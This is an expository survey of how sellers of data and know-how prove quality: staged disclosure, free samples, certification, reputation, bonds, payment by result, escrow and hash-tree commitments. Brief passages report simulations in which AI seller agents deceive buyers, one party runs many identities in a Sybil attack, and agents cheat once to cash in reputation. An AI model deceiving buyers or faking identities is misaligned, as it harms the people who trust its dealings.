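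Rivera Mora and Rodriguez find that revealing information in steps raises the seller's average revenue when buyer and seller disagree about the odds. In their example, scaled up here to a decision worth 1,000 dollars, a manager has a view on whether the firm's data is vulnerable and is 90% sure of it, while a security tester thinks the odds are even. The manager would pay at most 100 dollars for a conclusive test. The tester instead offers a free first test that either confirms the manager's view or reduces the manager's confidence to 50%, which makes a conclusive test worth 500 dollars to the manager. The tester thinks the second result has a 5 in 9 chance, and so expects to earn about 278 dollars on average. The manager thinks it has a 1 in 5 chance, and so expects to pay only 100 dollars on average. They conclude that banning free first tests could sometimes protect buyers.

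Selling information in steps may also help when the buyer knows something the seller doesn't. *Optimal Mechanisms for Selling Information* (2012) shows that selling information may take a series of payments and partial disclosures, whereas a seller of ordinary goods can ask buyers what they want, take payment once and deliver.

### Dividing the log and the rules

The log suits most of these methods because its owner can divide it into parts that are still useful. Suppose it covers ten types of pump, with 2,000 repairs for each. The owner can give away everything about one type and still have nine tenths of the log to sell to a factory that uses all ten. Giving away 2,000 repairs spread across all the types would lower the value of the rest more, because the first records a buyer sees are the most useful. In the model of Hu and colleagues, going from 2,000 to 4,000 records halves the error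 of an estimate, while going from 18,000 to 20,000 reduces it by only a tenth.

It is less clear what the free part proves. In the 2002 model, manufacturers can judge any know-how they have seen, and a weak seller cannot reveal what it doesn't have. But a factory can't tell whether a repair record is genuine just by reading it. Even if all 2,000 free records are genuine, an owner with no others could have shown them. The factory can infer more if it picks the records at random, but that is statistical evidence, not a signal. The 2002 model helps most if the owner also puts up a bond and agrees to be paid according to how many faults the log identifies correctly.

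The page of rules is much harder to divide, because one rule is little evidence about the others. Revealing the best four gives away much of the value, while revealing the worst four leads the factory to expect little of the rest. The owner could sell the rules one at a time, so that the factory could try each on its pumps before paying for the next. But a rule about rare faults could take years to test, and the factory might never buy the last few.

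Charging a buyer to keep the rules from its competitors suits the rules better, because the owner does not have to divide them. If two maintenance companies bid for the same contracts, the owner could give all twelve rules to one and ask to be paid not to tell the other. But the payment has to depend on profits that result from the rules, and a maintenance company's profits depend on many other things. The second company might also learn a rule by noticing that its rival's mechanics check couplings first. The method would fail with a cement works and a dairy, since neither loses anything if the other's pumps run well.

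### When many buyers can have copies

Every sale of know-how in Anton and Yao's models relies on exclusivity. In the 2002 example with a 50,000 dollar bond, the seller earns 100,000 dollars. Half of that is what the remaining know-how adds to the winning manufacturer's own prospects, and half is what the winner would lose if its rival got it instead. A log that a hundred factories can buy gives none of them an advantage, and factories that don't compete have no reason to pay for an advantage. Anton and Yao found that selling to both manufacturers weakens the incentives to reveal honestly. However, Anton and Yao expect the free part to hurt the seller less if the buyers serve separate markets, since it no longer helps a competitor of the eventual buyer.

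Showing different parts to different prospective buyers also becomes risky. If the owner shows each of ten factories the repairs for a different pump type, the factories can combine them into the whole log.

The larger danger is resale. *Reselling Information* (Ali, Chen-Zion and Lillethun, 2020) models a seller who bargains separately with several buyers, each of whom can resell what it buys. Once one buyer has the information, its price falls towards zero, because the seller and that buyer now compete to sell it to the others. Buyers who foresee this would rather wait than be first. Suppose two factories each value the log at 1. If neither could resell it, the owner would get half the value from each. If they can, and everyone trades as soon as they meet, the owner gets almost nothing. The owner does best by refusing to sell to one factory until the other has bought, which earns half the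 value from the first buyer and almost nothing from the second.

Ali and colleagues found a way around the resale problem that relies on the price falling as buyers resell the log. With ten factories, the owner creates nine tokens that have no value in themselves, sells them, and then sells the log to the factory left without one. Factories with a token can wait and get the log for almost nothing, while the last factory has to pay the first buyer's price. Factories will therefore pay almost as much for a token as for the log, and the owner earns about as much as if nobody could resell.

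Their model leaves out the difficulty of showing that information is genuine, which Leppälä argued limits resellers too. It also leaves out the harm to a buyer when competitors have the same information, which could stop a maintenance company from reselling the log to its rivals. The danger of resale is greater when buyers do not compete.

Ali and colleagues suggest that sellers could get a similar effect by splitting information into parts that are useful only together. The log's owner could put the symptoms in one file and the repairs in another, each in a different order, and withhold the list that matches them. The owner would release the list only after every factory had paid for the two files. The twelve rules cannot be split this way, since each one is useful without the others.

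## Free samples as evidence of quality

A factory can estimate the accuracy of the whole log by checking 100 of its 20,000 repairs, chosen at random, so the owner gives away only half a percent of the log. If 80 of the 100 name the fault correctly, the whole log is probably right between 72% and 88% of the time. That is enough to distinguish it from a log that is right 60% of the time, which would be worth only a third as much. A random sample of 100 would be about as informative for a log of a million repairs, because precision depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the log.

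Yet few sellers publish samples. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DaDaDa*, catalogued 16,147 products on nine data marketplaces and found downloadable samples for 255 of them. All 255 were on Datarade, where they made up about 6% of the products. The count excludes trials that run inside a marketplace's own system and samples that sellers send privately. Private samples may be common, since more than 4,500 of the products had no listed price and buyers had to negotiate.

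Sellers are sometimes reluctant to offer samples for practical reasons. The data marketplace Narrative wrote in *Send sample data to prospective buyers with zero cost data streams* (2022) that arranging a sample had historically taken days or even weeks because of extra contracts and custom engineering. A seller can also have a strategic reason to withhold samples, even if they cost nothing to send.

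### A model of free trials

*Signaling in Data Markets via Free Samples* (Ananthakrishnan, Fallah and Jordan, 2026) models a buyer who wants to estimate a quantity, such as the average life of a bearing. Several sellers have relevant records. Each seller's records are right on average but scatter around the true value. Variance, the usual measure of scatter, is low for good data and high for bad data, and the buyer cannot see which kind a seller has.

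Events happen in this order:

1. Each seller commits to a number of free records, from none up to some maximum. One record alone is not an option, because a single record has no scatter to measure.
2. A buyer arrives. Each seller finds out how good its data is for this buyer's question and what each record will cost to supply.
3. The sellers hand over the free records they promised and report their costs, truthfully or not.
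4. The buyer measures the scatter of each free sample and revises its beliefs.
5. The buyer holds an auction and buys more records from one seller.

Sellers commit to how much they will show before they know how good their data will be, so a seller who shows nothing doesn't change the buyer's estimate of the data's quality. In Anton and Yao's model, by contrast, inventors already know how good their ideas are when they decide how much to reveal.

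Let $\sigma_L^2$ and $\sigma_H^2$ be the low and high variances, $m$ the number of free records and $S^2$ the variance the buyer measures in them. If the records follow a bell curve, the measured scatter is

$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{\sigma_H}{\sigma_L}\right)^{m-1}\exp\left(-\frac{(\sigma_H^2-\sigma_L^2)(m-1)S^2}{2\sigma_H^2\sigma_L^2}\right)$$

times as likely to come from good data as from bad. Suppose the two variances are 1 and 4 and equally likely, and five free records have a measured variance of 1. Then $\Lambda$ is 3.57, and the buyer becomes 78% sure that the data is good.

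The auction must account for costs as well as quality. A seller with low costs is tempted to report high ones, so the buyer must pay a premium to make honest reporting worthwhile. The virtual cost, $\psi$, is the reported cost plus this premium. If costs are spread evenly between 0.50 and 2.00 dollars per record, a seller whose cost is 1.00 has a virtual cost of 1.50.

The buyer chooses the seller with the lowest believed variance times virtual cost, because that seller offers the most precision per dollar. Buying $n$ records leaves an error of $\bar\sigma^2/n$, where $\bar\sigma^2$ is the believed variance, and costs the buyer $\lambda\psi n$, where $\lambda$ converts dollars into units of error. The sum of the two is smallest at

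$$n = \frac{\bar\sigma}{\sqrt{\lambda\psi}}$$

The buyer rounds this down to a whole number. If $\lambda\psi$ is 0.0001, the purchases are as follows:

| Free sample | Buyer's confidence that the data is good | Believed variance | Records bought if the seller wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 2.50 | 158 |
| 5 records, measured variance 3 | 15% | 3.55 | 188 |
| 5 records, measured variance 1 | 78% | 1.66 | 128 |
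| 20 records, measured variance 1 | 99.8% | 1.01 | 100 |

A seller who proves that its data is good is more likely to win the auction but sells 37% fewer records. The buyer needs 158 records to make up for its doubts about the data, but only 100 without those doubts.

### Why every seller may show nothing

Suppose two sellers have costs from $0.50 to $2.00 and the same two variances, and a free sample would fully reveal quality. If neither shows a sample, the seller with the lower cost wins. Call each seller's expected profit in that case 100.

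If one seller shows a sample and its data turns out to be good, it wins unless its virtual cost is more than 2.5 times its rival's, but it sells fewer records, and its expected profit is 142. If its data turns out to be bad, it wins only when its virtual cost is below 62.5% of its rival's, and its expected profit falls to 43. The average is 93, so the seller is better off showing nothing. Its rival faces the same choice, so neither shows a sample.

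Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that, with any number of sellers, a seller can earn more by showing no sample if the gap between good and bad data is wide enough. Suppose good data has a variance of 1, bad data has a variance of 10,000, and each seller's data has a 90% chance of being good. Buyers then believe that a seller who shows nothing has a variance of about 1,001, and a buyer who chooses that seller takes 3,163 records to allow for the chance that the data is bad. A seller who proves that its data is good sells only 100 records. A seller whose sample looks bad sells none, because its believed variance is ten times its rivals' while the highest virtual cost is only seven times the lowest. With five such sellers, showing nothing earns about three times as much as showing a conclusive sample.

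### How competition changes the result

Adding a third seller to the first example, where the variances are 1 and 4, reverses the result. If the other two sellers show nothing, a seller who also shows nothing again earns 100, while one who shows a sample expects to earn 225 with good data and 38 with bad, or about 132 on average. A seller who relies on low cost alone now has to beat two rivals instead of one, and good data that the buyer can recognize helps against both.

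The paper's second theorem is that, whatever the variances and the odds, all sellers show the maximum number of records once there are enough of them, and no other outcome is stable if the buyer follows the purchasing rule above. The proof depends on a limit to how good a small sample can look. With variances of 1 and 4, a seller who shows four records can never bring its believed variance below 1.33, however tightly those records cluster. A seller who shows five can bring it down to 1.18.

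Suppose sellers can show at most five samples, and each seller who shows five has a 5% chance of both looking nearly perfect and having costs near the bottom of the range. A seller who shows only four cannot beat such a rival. The chance of facing no such rival is 60% with ten rivals who show five samples, but only 0.6% with a hundred. The profit of a seller who shows all five also falls as the market grows, but far more slowly.

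Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also simulated markets of two to ten sellers, in which each seller could show at most five records and had a 60% chance of having good data. With ten sellers, the only outcome they found was that everyone showed all five records. With five sellers, it was stable either for everyone to show nothing or for everyone to show two records when the standard deviation of bad data was 140 to 250 times that of good data. At a ratio of 140, one good record is as informative as 19,600 bad ones, so showing nothing is stable in a market of five sellers only when the gap in quality is extreme. Where the gap was small, sellers showed all five records. The two-seller example above has the opposite result by a small margin, probably because its samples are conclusive and its odds of good data are lower.

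Free samples should therefore be common in markets with many interchangeable sellers. The owner of an unusual repair log, who may have no close competitor, has less reason to offer them.

### When the buyer is a competitor

A sample costs the seller more if the buyer is a competitor. *Data Evaluation*, by Zheng, Tian and Li, studies a firm that sells data to another firm and then competes with it to sell products. The data helps forecast demand, so it is worth more when demand varies a lot. Only the seller knows how much demand varies.

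Suppose the data is worth 100 to the buyer if demand is volatile and 60 if it is steady. If the buyer knew which was true, the seller would charge the full value and give nothing away. Since the buyer doesn't know, a seller in a steady market would claim that demand is volatile and ask for 100. A seller in a volatile market can prevent this by giving away a sample worth 40 and charging 60 for the rest. A seller in a steady market can get 60 without giving anything away, so it gains nothing by copying.

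The seller with the more valuable data then receives 60, the same as if the buyer had mistaken its data for the ordinary kind. The sample proves that the data is worth more, but the buyer gets all of the extra value.

Zheng and colleagues find that this seller does better by selling only part of the data. The partial sale brings in less than 60, but it leaves the competitor with a poorer forecast. According to *Data Evaluation*, this is why free samples increase both the amount of data sold and the payment for it while reducing the better seller's profit.

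Sellers may do better still by leaving the buyer uncertain. If four sellers in five have data worth 100 and the rest have data worth 60, an uncertain buyer will pay up to 92 for a full dataset (0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 60). When valuable data is common enough, both kinds of seller earn more from an uncertain buyer than from one who can tell them apart.

In the main version of this model, the free data is a signal, like the know-how that Anton and Yao's inventors give away. The buyer learns from how much data the owner gives away, not from its contents. The factory that checks 100 random repairs learns from the repairs themselves. This costs the owner much less, but it works only if the sample is honest and the buyer can judge it.

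### Buyers who use the free records

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues assume that the buyer uses free records only to judge quality and does not put them into its estimate. They justify this by pointing to licences that allow evaluation only and to systems that let a buyer examine data but not keep it. If the buyer could keep the free records and use them in its estimate, each one would replace a record it would have bought. For example, a buyer who wants 158 records and receives 16 from each of ten sellers would already have 160 and would buy none.

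*Providing Data Samples for Free* (Drakopoulos and Makhdoumi, 2023) examines the case where the buyer does benefit from the sample. If the buyer wants a precise estimate for its own sake, the sample improves the estimate and, as intuition suggests, makes the rest of the data less valuable, so the seller should sell everything at once.

The result can change if the buyer needs the data for a decision, such as what price to charge, and starts from a wrong estimate. The free records can then make the rest more valuable to the buyer by showing that its estimate may be wrong, as the free security test did in the example from Rivera Mora and Rodriguez. Giving away records for this purpose is profitable only if the buyer is wrong more often than it expects.

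Drakopoulos and Makhdoumi find that the best way for sellers who release data at a steady rate to charge is a running fee for a time, then a lump sum for everything that remains.

Marketplaces try to limit what a buyer can take from a trial. Snowflake, a company whose software stores and shares business data, requires sellers to offer a trial with every paid product on its public marketplace, but not with paid products they offer privately. According to Snowflake's *Prepare data for a listing*, the seller can restrict the trial to part of the data, a fixed period, or both. In one of its examples, trial users see only the rows from the past seven days. Snowflake also has a "limited trial" product, which gives customers either a sample or access for 1 to 90 days. They can then request the full data.

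A time limit protects data that soon goes out of date, such as share prices. It does little to protect the repair log, because a factory with access to all 20,000 repairs for a month could have its agent look up every fault its pumps have ever had. Snowflake's *Explore listings* says that when a trial expires, other accounts in the same organization can start a new one. The owner of the log would do better to limit the number of records in the trial.

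### Samples that the seller chooses

The model also assumes that free records come from the same source as the records for sale, and that sellers cannot pick the best ones. A log that is right 60% of the time contains 12,000 correct repairs. Its owner can pick 80 correct repairs and 20 wrong ones, and the sample will look exactly like an honest one from a log that is right 80% of the time. A buyer who suspects this should ignore the sample.

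Snowflake advises that a sample should ideally have the same columns as the full product and similar ranges and distributions of values. In its example, a dog-grooming business could offer complete data for one breed, complete data for one past month, or synthetic data about a breed that does not exist.

The first two contain real records, but the seller chooses which breed or month to show and can pick the best. The synthetic data shows how the product is laid out but is not evidence of its quality. Many products also have a preview of up to ten rows, and the seller selects the "featured" tables that customers see first.

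Such samples can still help a buyer judge whether the data suits its needs. A factory that uses only centrifugal pumps will learn more about whether the log suits it from a few centrifugal pump repairs than from random ones. It can also check whether its software can read the file. Narrative lists this compatibility, along with quality, among the things buyers need to verify.

The buyer should choose the rows if the sample is meant to show quality. It could pick 100 numbers between 1 and 20,000 and ask for those repairs. The owner must fix the contents and order of the log before the buyer picks, or it could put a good repair under every number the buyer names. Cryptographic methods, which a later section describes, can prove that a sample was random even if the buyer doesn't trust the owner.

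### What a small sample cannot show

Even an honest random sample is poor evidence about rare records. Suppose a dangerous fault accounts for one repair in a thousand, and the log contains 20 examples. A random sample of 100 repairs has a 90% chance of including none of them, and a sample of 1,000 still has a 36% chance. To be 95% sure of seeing at least one, the factory would need a sample of about 2,800 repairs, or 14% of the log. If those 20 repairs are the main reason to buy the log, a sample of 100 gives the factory little evidence about whether they exist, because it would probably include none of them even if they do.

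If three rules chosen at random from the page of twelve are all good, that is meaningful evidence of the page's quality, since a page with six good rules and six bad ones would produce this result only 9% of the time. But because the page is so short, the sample gives away a quarter of it, whereas a sample of 100 repairs gives away half a percent of the log.

Zhang and Zhu (2025) found in *Neither Consent nor Property* that buyers in China's data market often asked hospitals for sample extracts before signing a contract. Buyers also commonly bought a small dataset first, to test whether it improved their models, and expanded the purchase later. The fieldwork, done between 2022 and 2025, included more than 30 interviews, four months inside the research institute of the Shanghai Data Exchange, and legal work for a start-up that needed medical images.

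With a paid pilot of this kind, the seller no longer gives the sample away, but the problem of rare cases remains. Buyers of medical AI data often lack these cases, and 10,000 more routine images may add very little. Zhang and Zhu found that buyers couldn't tell from samples how many rare cases a hospital had, or whether its labels and other details were reliable across the whole collection. They write that buyers "price the dataset by pricing the seller", relying mainly on the hospital's official rank because they believe top hospitals see more unusual patients and keep better records.

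## Certificates, reputation and payment after the result

Buyers who judge a hospital's images by its official rank are trusting someone else's assessment of the seller. The owner of the repair log could offer a similar assessment of the log by hiring an engineering firm to check 500 of the repairs against factory records and publish its findings. This is certification, in which a third party examines a good and reports on its quality. Buyers learn something about the log, but only the certifier has to see its contents.

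What buyers learn from certification depends on who hires the certifier. Stahl and Strausz (2017) explain that if sellers usually pay, buyers suspect a seller who doesn't of hiding something, so a missing certificate is also informative. If the buyer pays, the buyer learns nothing unless the inspection takes place.

### Why a certifier may reveal little

*Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) showed that, under certain conditions, the best policy for a certifier with no competitors is to report only whether quality passes a minimum standard, which reveals almost nothing.

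Suppose logs are worth between 0 and 300 dollars per fault to buyers, with every value equally likely, and only the owner knows what a particular log is worth. The certifier charges every owner the same fee. If it publishes exact values, it earns the most by charging 75 dollars. Owners of logs worth more than 150 dollars pay the fee, and the others sell without a certificate for 75 dollars, the average value of their logs. Since half the owners pay, the certifier earns an average of 37.50 dollars per owner.

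Now suppose the certifier refuses certificates only to worthless logs. Buyers will pay 150, the average value, for any log with a certificate, and nothing for a log without one. The owners of all other logs will pay a fee of just under 150, because they would otherwise sell for nothing. The certifier earns four times as much, and buyers learn almost nothing. Lizzeri found that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything.

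The flat fee is part of the reason. *On the (Ir)Relevance of Fee Structures in Certification* (Pollrich and Strausz, 2023) shows that a certifier can earn the same profit from exact reports if its fee rises with the result. In the example, it would charge the owner of a log worth 200 a fee of 200, and still earn 150 on average. But such a fee gives the certifier a reason to inflate its grades. Regulators blamed fees of this kind for the poor performance of credit rating agencies before the financial crisis of 2007–09, and proposed flat fees instead. In the paper's model, flat fees do not change the certifier's profit or the efficiency of trade, but they leave buyers less informed.

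Vague certificates give people less reason to bribe the certifier. However, *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) points out that producers who can choose how good to make their product have no reason to invest in quality unless buyers get some information about it.

Simple labels are common. According to *Coarse Grades*, the voluntary Energy Star label on American appliances shows only that a product meets a standard, while the mandatory EnergyGuide label gives its expected energy use. Underwriters Laboratory also issues pass/fail labels and usually keeps the exact test results confidential. In *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019) expect pass/fail tests to dominate when sellers choose the test. They also find that under a monopoly certifier, the standard is higher than sellers would choose and fewer goods get tested.

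A log's owner may not know how accurate it is, in which case a useful certifier has to test it. In *Informative Certification*, Celik and Strausz (2026) find that a monopoly certifier reveals everything the seller already knows but does too little of this testing.

In this model, the certifier can sell blank certificates at many different prices, and everyone sees what each seller paid. Sellers who are more confident in their goods pay more, and buyers raise their offers to match. In the main example, efficient trade yields 100 for a high-quality good and nothing for a low-quality one. Trade yields 25 on average with no certificates, 33 when buyers know what sellers know, and 50 when tests reveal the quality exactly. The certifier stops at 33 and keeps all of it, because selling informative tests would mean leaving some profit to the most confident sellers.

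A certificate of accuracy also doesn't show whether the log suits a factory full of piston pumps. Certificates that record how much computing work went into an agent's memory have the same limitation. *Beyond Provenance* (Chen, Qin and Lin, 2026) argues that a memory can be authentic and take a lot of computing to produce, yet still be worthless to a buyer.

### Reputation

A seller's reputation is what buyers believe about it because of its past dealings. It encourages honesty when cheating would cost the seller future sales. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) treats reputation as a kind of capital that depends on how good the seller's record is and how much evidence supports it, so five perfect ratings attract less business than five hundred. A seller can maintain this capital or cash it in by cheating once and starting again under a new name.

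Suppose a data seller earns 1,000 dollars a month honestly and could make 5,000 by selling one worthless file. If rebuilding the business under a new name would take a year, cheating could cost the seller as much as 12,000 in lost earnings. With a three-month rebuild, the loss would be at most 3,000, so cheating would be profitable. A better reputation also makes cheating more tempting, because customers trust the seller with larger sums.

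Reputation gives buyers little assurance in a one-off sale. A company that is leaving the pump business and selling its log once has no future sales to lose. New sellers may be honest and have an excellent log, but without a track record they may have to accept the price of an average log or sell cheaply until they have built one.

Both problems are worse in markets where AI agents trade with each other, because new identities cost very little. *AgentValve* (2026) reports more than 550,000 agent identities registered in blockchain-based AI markets by October 2026. One party can register many identities and have them recommend each other (a Sybil attack).

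Payment histories make this harder to do. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used 66 million payments between agents, worth 6.1 million dollars, to rate providers by their links with sellers that a buyer already trusts. In simulated attacks on 813 buyers, manipulating the ratings cost the equivalent of 20% of the buyers' total spending, which made the ratings about 23 times harder to manipulate than those from a standard method based on what similar buyers chose. But the average payment was only about nine cents, and a long history of such small sales is weak evidence about a seller offering a log for 20,000 dollars.

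Buyers also have to use the ratings. *Agent Bazaar* (2026) simulated a used-car market with twelve AI sellers, some of them secretly run by one deceptive party. Honest sellers kept near-perfect ratings, while the deceptive sellers' ratings fell to between 0.4 and 0.5. The AI buyers saw these ratings but did not use them systematically. When nine of the twelve sellers were deceptive, those nine took 10 to 17% of the revenue, and buyers made about 40% fewer bids than in a market with three deceptive sellers.

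### Checking the claim after delivery

Instead of relying on the seller's past, a buyer can ask for a specific claim about quality and check it once the data arrives. Hu and colleagues designed an auction that does this. Each seller states a price per record and a value of V, their measure of how uninformative each record is, so a lower V means better data. The buyer multiplies the two to get a score and chooses the seller with the lowest. The runner-up's score, $s_{(2)}$, then determines the price and quantity:

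$$\text{price per record} = \frac{s_{(2)}}{\tilde V}, \qquad n = \frac{\sqrt{\beta}\,\tilde V}{\sqrt{s_{(2)}}}$$

Here $\tilde V$ is the V that the winner claimed, and β is how much the buyer cares about accuracy. The total payment is $\sqrt{\beta s_{(2)}}$, which does not depend on the winner's bid.

Suppose the winner's records cost 1 dollar each to supply and have a V of 4, the runner-up's score is 9, and β is 90,000. The winner receives 900 dollars whatever V it claims, but the claim determines how many records it has to supply:

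| Claimed V | Records supplied | Payment (dollars) | Cost (dollars) | Profit (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (overstates quality) | 200 | 900 | 200 | 700 |
| 4 (true) | 400 | 900 | 400 | 500 |
| 4.4 (slightly understates quality) | 440 | 900 | 440 | 460 |

Without a check, overstating quality earns the seller another 200 dollars and doubles the error of the buyer's estimate. Hu and colleagues have the buyer estimate V from the delivered records and cancel the contract if the estimate is worse than the seller claimed. The buyer then pays nothing, and the seller still bears the cost of supplying the data. If the check catches overstatement 80% of the time, a seller who overstates loses 20 dollars on average (0.2 × 900 − 200).

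The check should be lenient, because an estimate from a limited number of records is sometimes wrong. If the buyer cancels whenever the estimate is at all worse than the claim, an honest seller fails about half the time, and the seller's expected profit falls from 500 to 50. If the buyer allows for chance, so that an honest seller fails only 5% of the time, it is 455.

If the buyer could measure V perfectly, no seller could do better than to report its true cost and quality. Hu and colleagues prove that when the check is imperfect, a seller can do almost as well as possible by slightly understating its quality and slightly raising its price, to allow for the risk of failing the check. As the buyer purchases more records, both adjustments shrink towards zero, and the buyer's result approaches what it would get if it had known the quality from the start.

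The auction was tested on a simulated market built from CIFAR-10H, a collection of images with labels from many people. The buyer wanted to know how often people agreed with an image classifier. Each seller stated how many independent labels it had per image, which is hard to verify because a seller can reuse labels. Without a check, a seller did best by exaggerating as much as possible. A strict check led sellers to understate their quality considerably, while a lenient one led them to understate it only slightly.

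The method needs a measure of quality that the buyer can estimate from the delivered data, and it assumes that the buyer follows the rules. In the main analysis, a buyer who cancels the contract keeps the data and pays nothing, so a dishonest buyer would always claim that the check failed.

### Bonds

Cancelling the whole payment is a severe penalty, and a bond lets the two sides choose a smaller one. The seller deposits money with a third party and loses it if a check shows that the seller overstated the quality.

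Suppose a seller gains 200 dollars by overstating quality if nobody notices and gains nothing if somebody does. If checks catch the seller 80% of the time, the expected gain is 40 dollars (0.2 × 200) and the expected loss is 80% of the bond. Any bond above 50 dollars therefore makes overstating unprofitable. In general, if a check catches the seller with probability q and the gain is G, the bond B must satisfy

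$$B > \frac{1-q}{q}\,G$$

The bond must exceed 200 dollars if checks work half the time and 800 dollars if they work one time in five.

Large bonds also hurt honest sellers. If a check wrongly fails an honest seller 5% of the time, an 800-dollar bond costs that seller 40 dollars on average, compared with 2.50 for a 50-dollar bond. Gatta and colleagues similarly find that deposits discourage AI agents from cheating but make honest work more expensive. A bond can make up for a new seller's lack of reputation, but only if the seller can afford to post one.

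### Paying for the improvement

Buyers can also pay according to how much the data helps them, without judging its quality first. *A Marketplace for Data* (Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar, 2018) gives the example of a logistics company that wants better demand forecasts. The company cannot tell which shops' records of customer traffic would help, but it knows what bad forecasts cost. It therefore offers, say, 1,000 dollars for each percentage point of improvement. The marketplace trains a forecasting model on the shops' data, measures the improvement, charges the company and divides the money among the shops. The company receives only the forecasts, not the data.

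For the pump log, a factory might agree to pay half of what it saves. If the log raises the number of correct repairs from 50 to 80 out of a hundred, and each extra correct repair saves 1,000 dollars, the seller receives 15,000 dollars. A log of invented repairs earns nothing, and neither does a good log sold to a factory whose mechanics already know as much, because the payment depends on quality, fit and novelty. The seller now bears the risk that the log is no use to this buyer.

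Charging the full bid for each point would encourage the company to bid too little. In Agarwal and colleagues' design, the marketplace sets a price per point and adds noise to the data if the bid is lower. The charge is

$$r = b\,G(b) - \int_0^b G(z)\,dz$$

where b is the bid per point and G(b) is the improvement the company gets at that bid. Suppose the price is 1,000 dollars, and the company gets 4 points if it bids 1,000 but only 2 if it bids 500, with the improvement rising steadily between. The formula charges it 2,000 dollars for the higher bid and 500 for the lower one. A company that values each point at 1,000 dollars is then 2,000 better off if it bids honestly and 1,500 better off if it bids 500. If it had to pay its full bid for every point, it would gain nothing by bidding honestly and 1,000 by bidding 500.

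Dividing the money among sellers is harder. If two shops sell identical data, removing either one doesn't change the forecast, so paying each shop according to how much worse the forecast would be without it gives both nothing. Agarwal and colleagues start from the Shapley value, which averages a seller's contribution over every possible group of other sellers and gives each shop half. But a shop that lists its data twice then gets two thirds. They prevent this by reducing payments for similar data, so the marketplace no longer pays out everything it collects. They prove that this shortfall is unavoidable if sellers are anonymous.

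Fan, Rotello and Karimireddy (2025) found in *From Fairness to Truthfulness* that if a marketplace pays sellers by either of these measures, sellers can profit by misreporting what it costs them to share their data. Payment rules from auction theory correct this.

### Problems with paying by result

The buyer often controls the measurement. Agarwal and colleagues' proof that buyers bid honestly assumes that buyers do not alter the forecasting task. A factory that reports 65 correct repairs instead of 80 halves its payment to the log's owner. It could get the same result by claiming that its mechanics were already right 65% of the time.

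Even an honest factory may not know what caused an improvement. It might have hired a better mechanic in the same year, or had easier faults. Chance can also hide an improvement. If a log raises the accuracy of repairs from 50% to 60%, a factory that compares a hundred faults before the purchase with a hundred afterwards will see no improvement about 9% of the time. A factory with two faults a year can't measure the improvement.

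Charging in advance and refunding the factory if the log proves useless doesn't help, because the factory could get its money back and keep the log.

### Escrow, agreed tests and neutral measurers

In escrow, a third party holds the payment until the parties meet agreed conditions, so the buyer can't simply refuse to pay and the seller can't take the money without delivering. Gatta and colleagues describe ERC-8183, a standard proposed in February 2026 for escrow on the Ethereum blockchain. The client deposits the payment, the provider submits the work, and an evaluator decides whether to release the money or refund it. Escrow therefore needs an evaluator both sides trust.

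An agreed test makes the evaluator's job easier. Before the sale, the factory could provide records of past faults whose causes it already knows. The evaluator should pick 200 of them at random, so that the factory can't choose ones the log doesn't cover, and then have the same agent diagnose them with and without the log. The seller must not see the answers in advance. A newly hired mechanic would not affect the result, and the factory could not change its starting accuracy later.

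Sellers will still optimize for the test. In *Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing* (2026), a buyer commits to an evaluation method in advance and bases part of the winning seller's payment on the result. The sellers bid according to what the method is likely to measure, including its errors, rather than their true quality.

A marketplace can do the measuring itself. *LLM eBay* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for fine-tuned language models, which are models trained further for a particular purpose. Buyers want a model whose writing style is close to the one they need, because it takes less training to adapt. Each seller describes its model's style as a list of numbers. The platform gives the model hidden prompts, measures the style of its responses, and pays the seller more when the description matches.

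With the default settings, a seller charging 100 dollars expects to receive about 160 dollars per sale for an accurate description, and about 136 for one whose similarity to the true style is 0.8, where 1 is identical. A seller may still exaggerate if that attracts enough buyers. If supplying each copy costs 10 dollars, an honest seller with 10 buyers earns 1,500 dollars. Exaggerating would earn 1,386 with 11 buyers but 1,512 with 12. Shen and colleagues prove that honesty is best exactly when the profit from the extra buyers is no greater than the loss in payments from the buyers the seller would have had anyway.

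In a simulated market with 50 sellers, 40% of whom misdescribed their models, relying on sellers' descriptions achieved 85.5% of the benefit possible with perfect information. Checking the descriptions while paying a fixed price raised this to 93.6%, and adding the payments for accuracy raised it to 96.3%. In a test with real models, the method reduced the training buyers needed by 8.5% compared with relying on descriptions, with a plausible range of 1% to 16%. The results assume that sellers do not tailor their models to the platform's measurements.

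Having a neutral party run the test before delivery mostly solves the refund problem, because a factory that rejects the result never receives the log. But the neutral party has the same temptations as a certifier, and it has to see the content. An engineering firm could delete its copy of the log after the test, but an engineer who had tested the twelve rules would still know them. Neutral hardware, described in a later section, could run the test instead.

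## Proving facts about data without showing it

A firm that certifies the repair log has to read it, as does a neutral party that tests it for a buyer. Cryptography lets a buyer check some claims about a file that only its owner has read. The method that takes the least computation proves that the owner committed to the log's contents before the buyer picked a sample.

### Fixing the file before the buyer chooses

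A commitment is a short code, published in advance, that binds a seller to a file without revealing it. Sellers usually make one with a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a code of fixed length. The same file always gives the same code, changing even one comma gives a completely different code, and nobody knows how to find two files with the same code.

If the owner hashed the whole log at once, a buyer would need the whole log to check a single record. A hash tree, or Merkle tree, avoids this. The owner hashes each of the 20,000 records, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash, the root, is left. The owner publishes the root as the commitment. To reveal record 7,312, the owner hands over the record and the 15 hashes (480 bytes) that the buyer needs to recompute the root. If the result differs from the published root, the owner has changed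 the record.

Repair records are short and alike, so a buyer could try to guess unopened ones by hashing every plausible record. The owner prevents this by adding a long random number, called a salt, to each record before hashing it.

Suppose the buyer now picks 60 positions at random and the owner opens them. If $m$ of the log's $N$ records are worthless and the buyer opens $k$, the chance that every opened record looks sound is

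$$\binom{N-m}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}$$

If 5% of the 20,000 records are worthless, this is about 4.6%. Smaller faults are much harder to catch:

| Worthless records | All 60 openings look sound | All 300 openings look sound |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (5%) | 4.6% | almost never |
| 200 (1%) | 55% | 4.8% |
| 20 (0.1%) | 94% | 74% |

These figures assume that the buyer recognizes a worthless record, which may mean checking the opened ones against the factories' own files.

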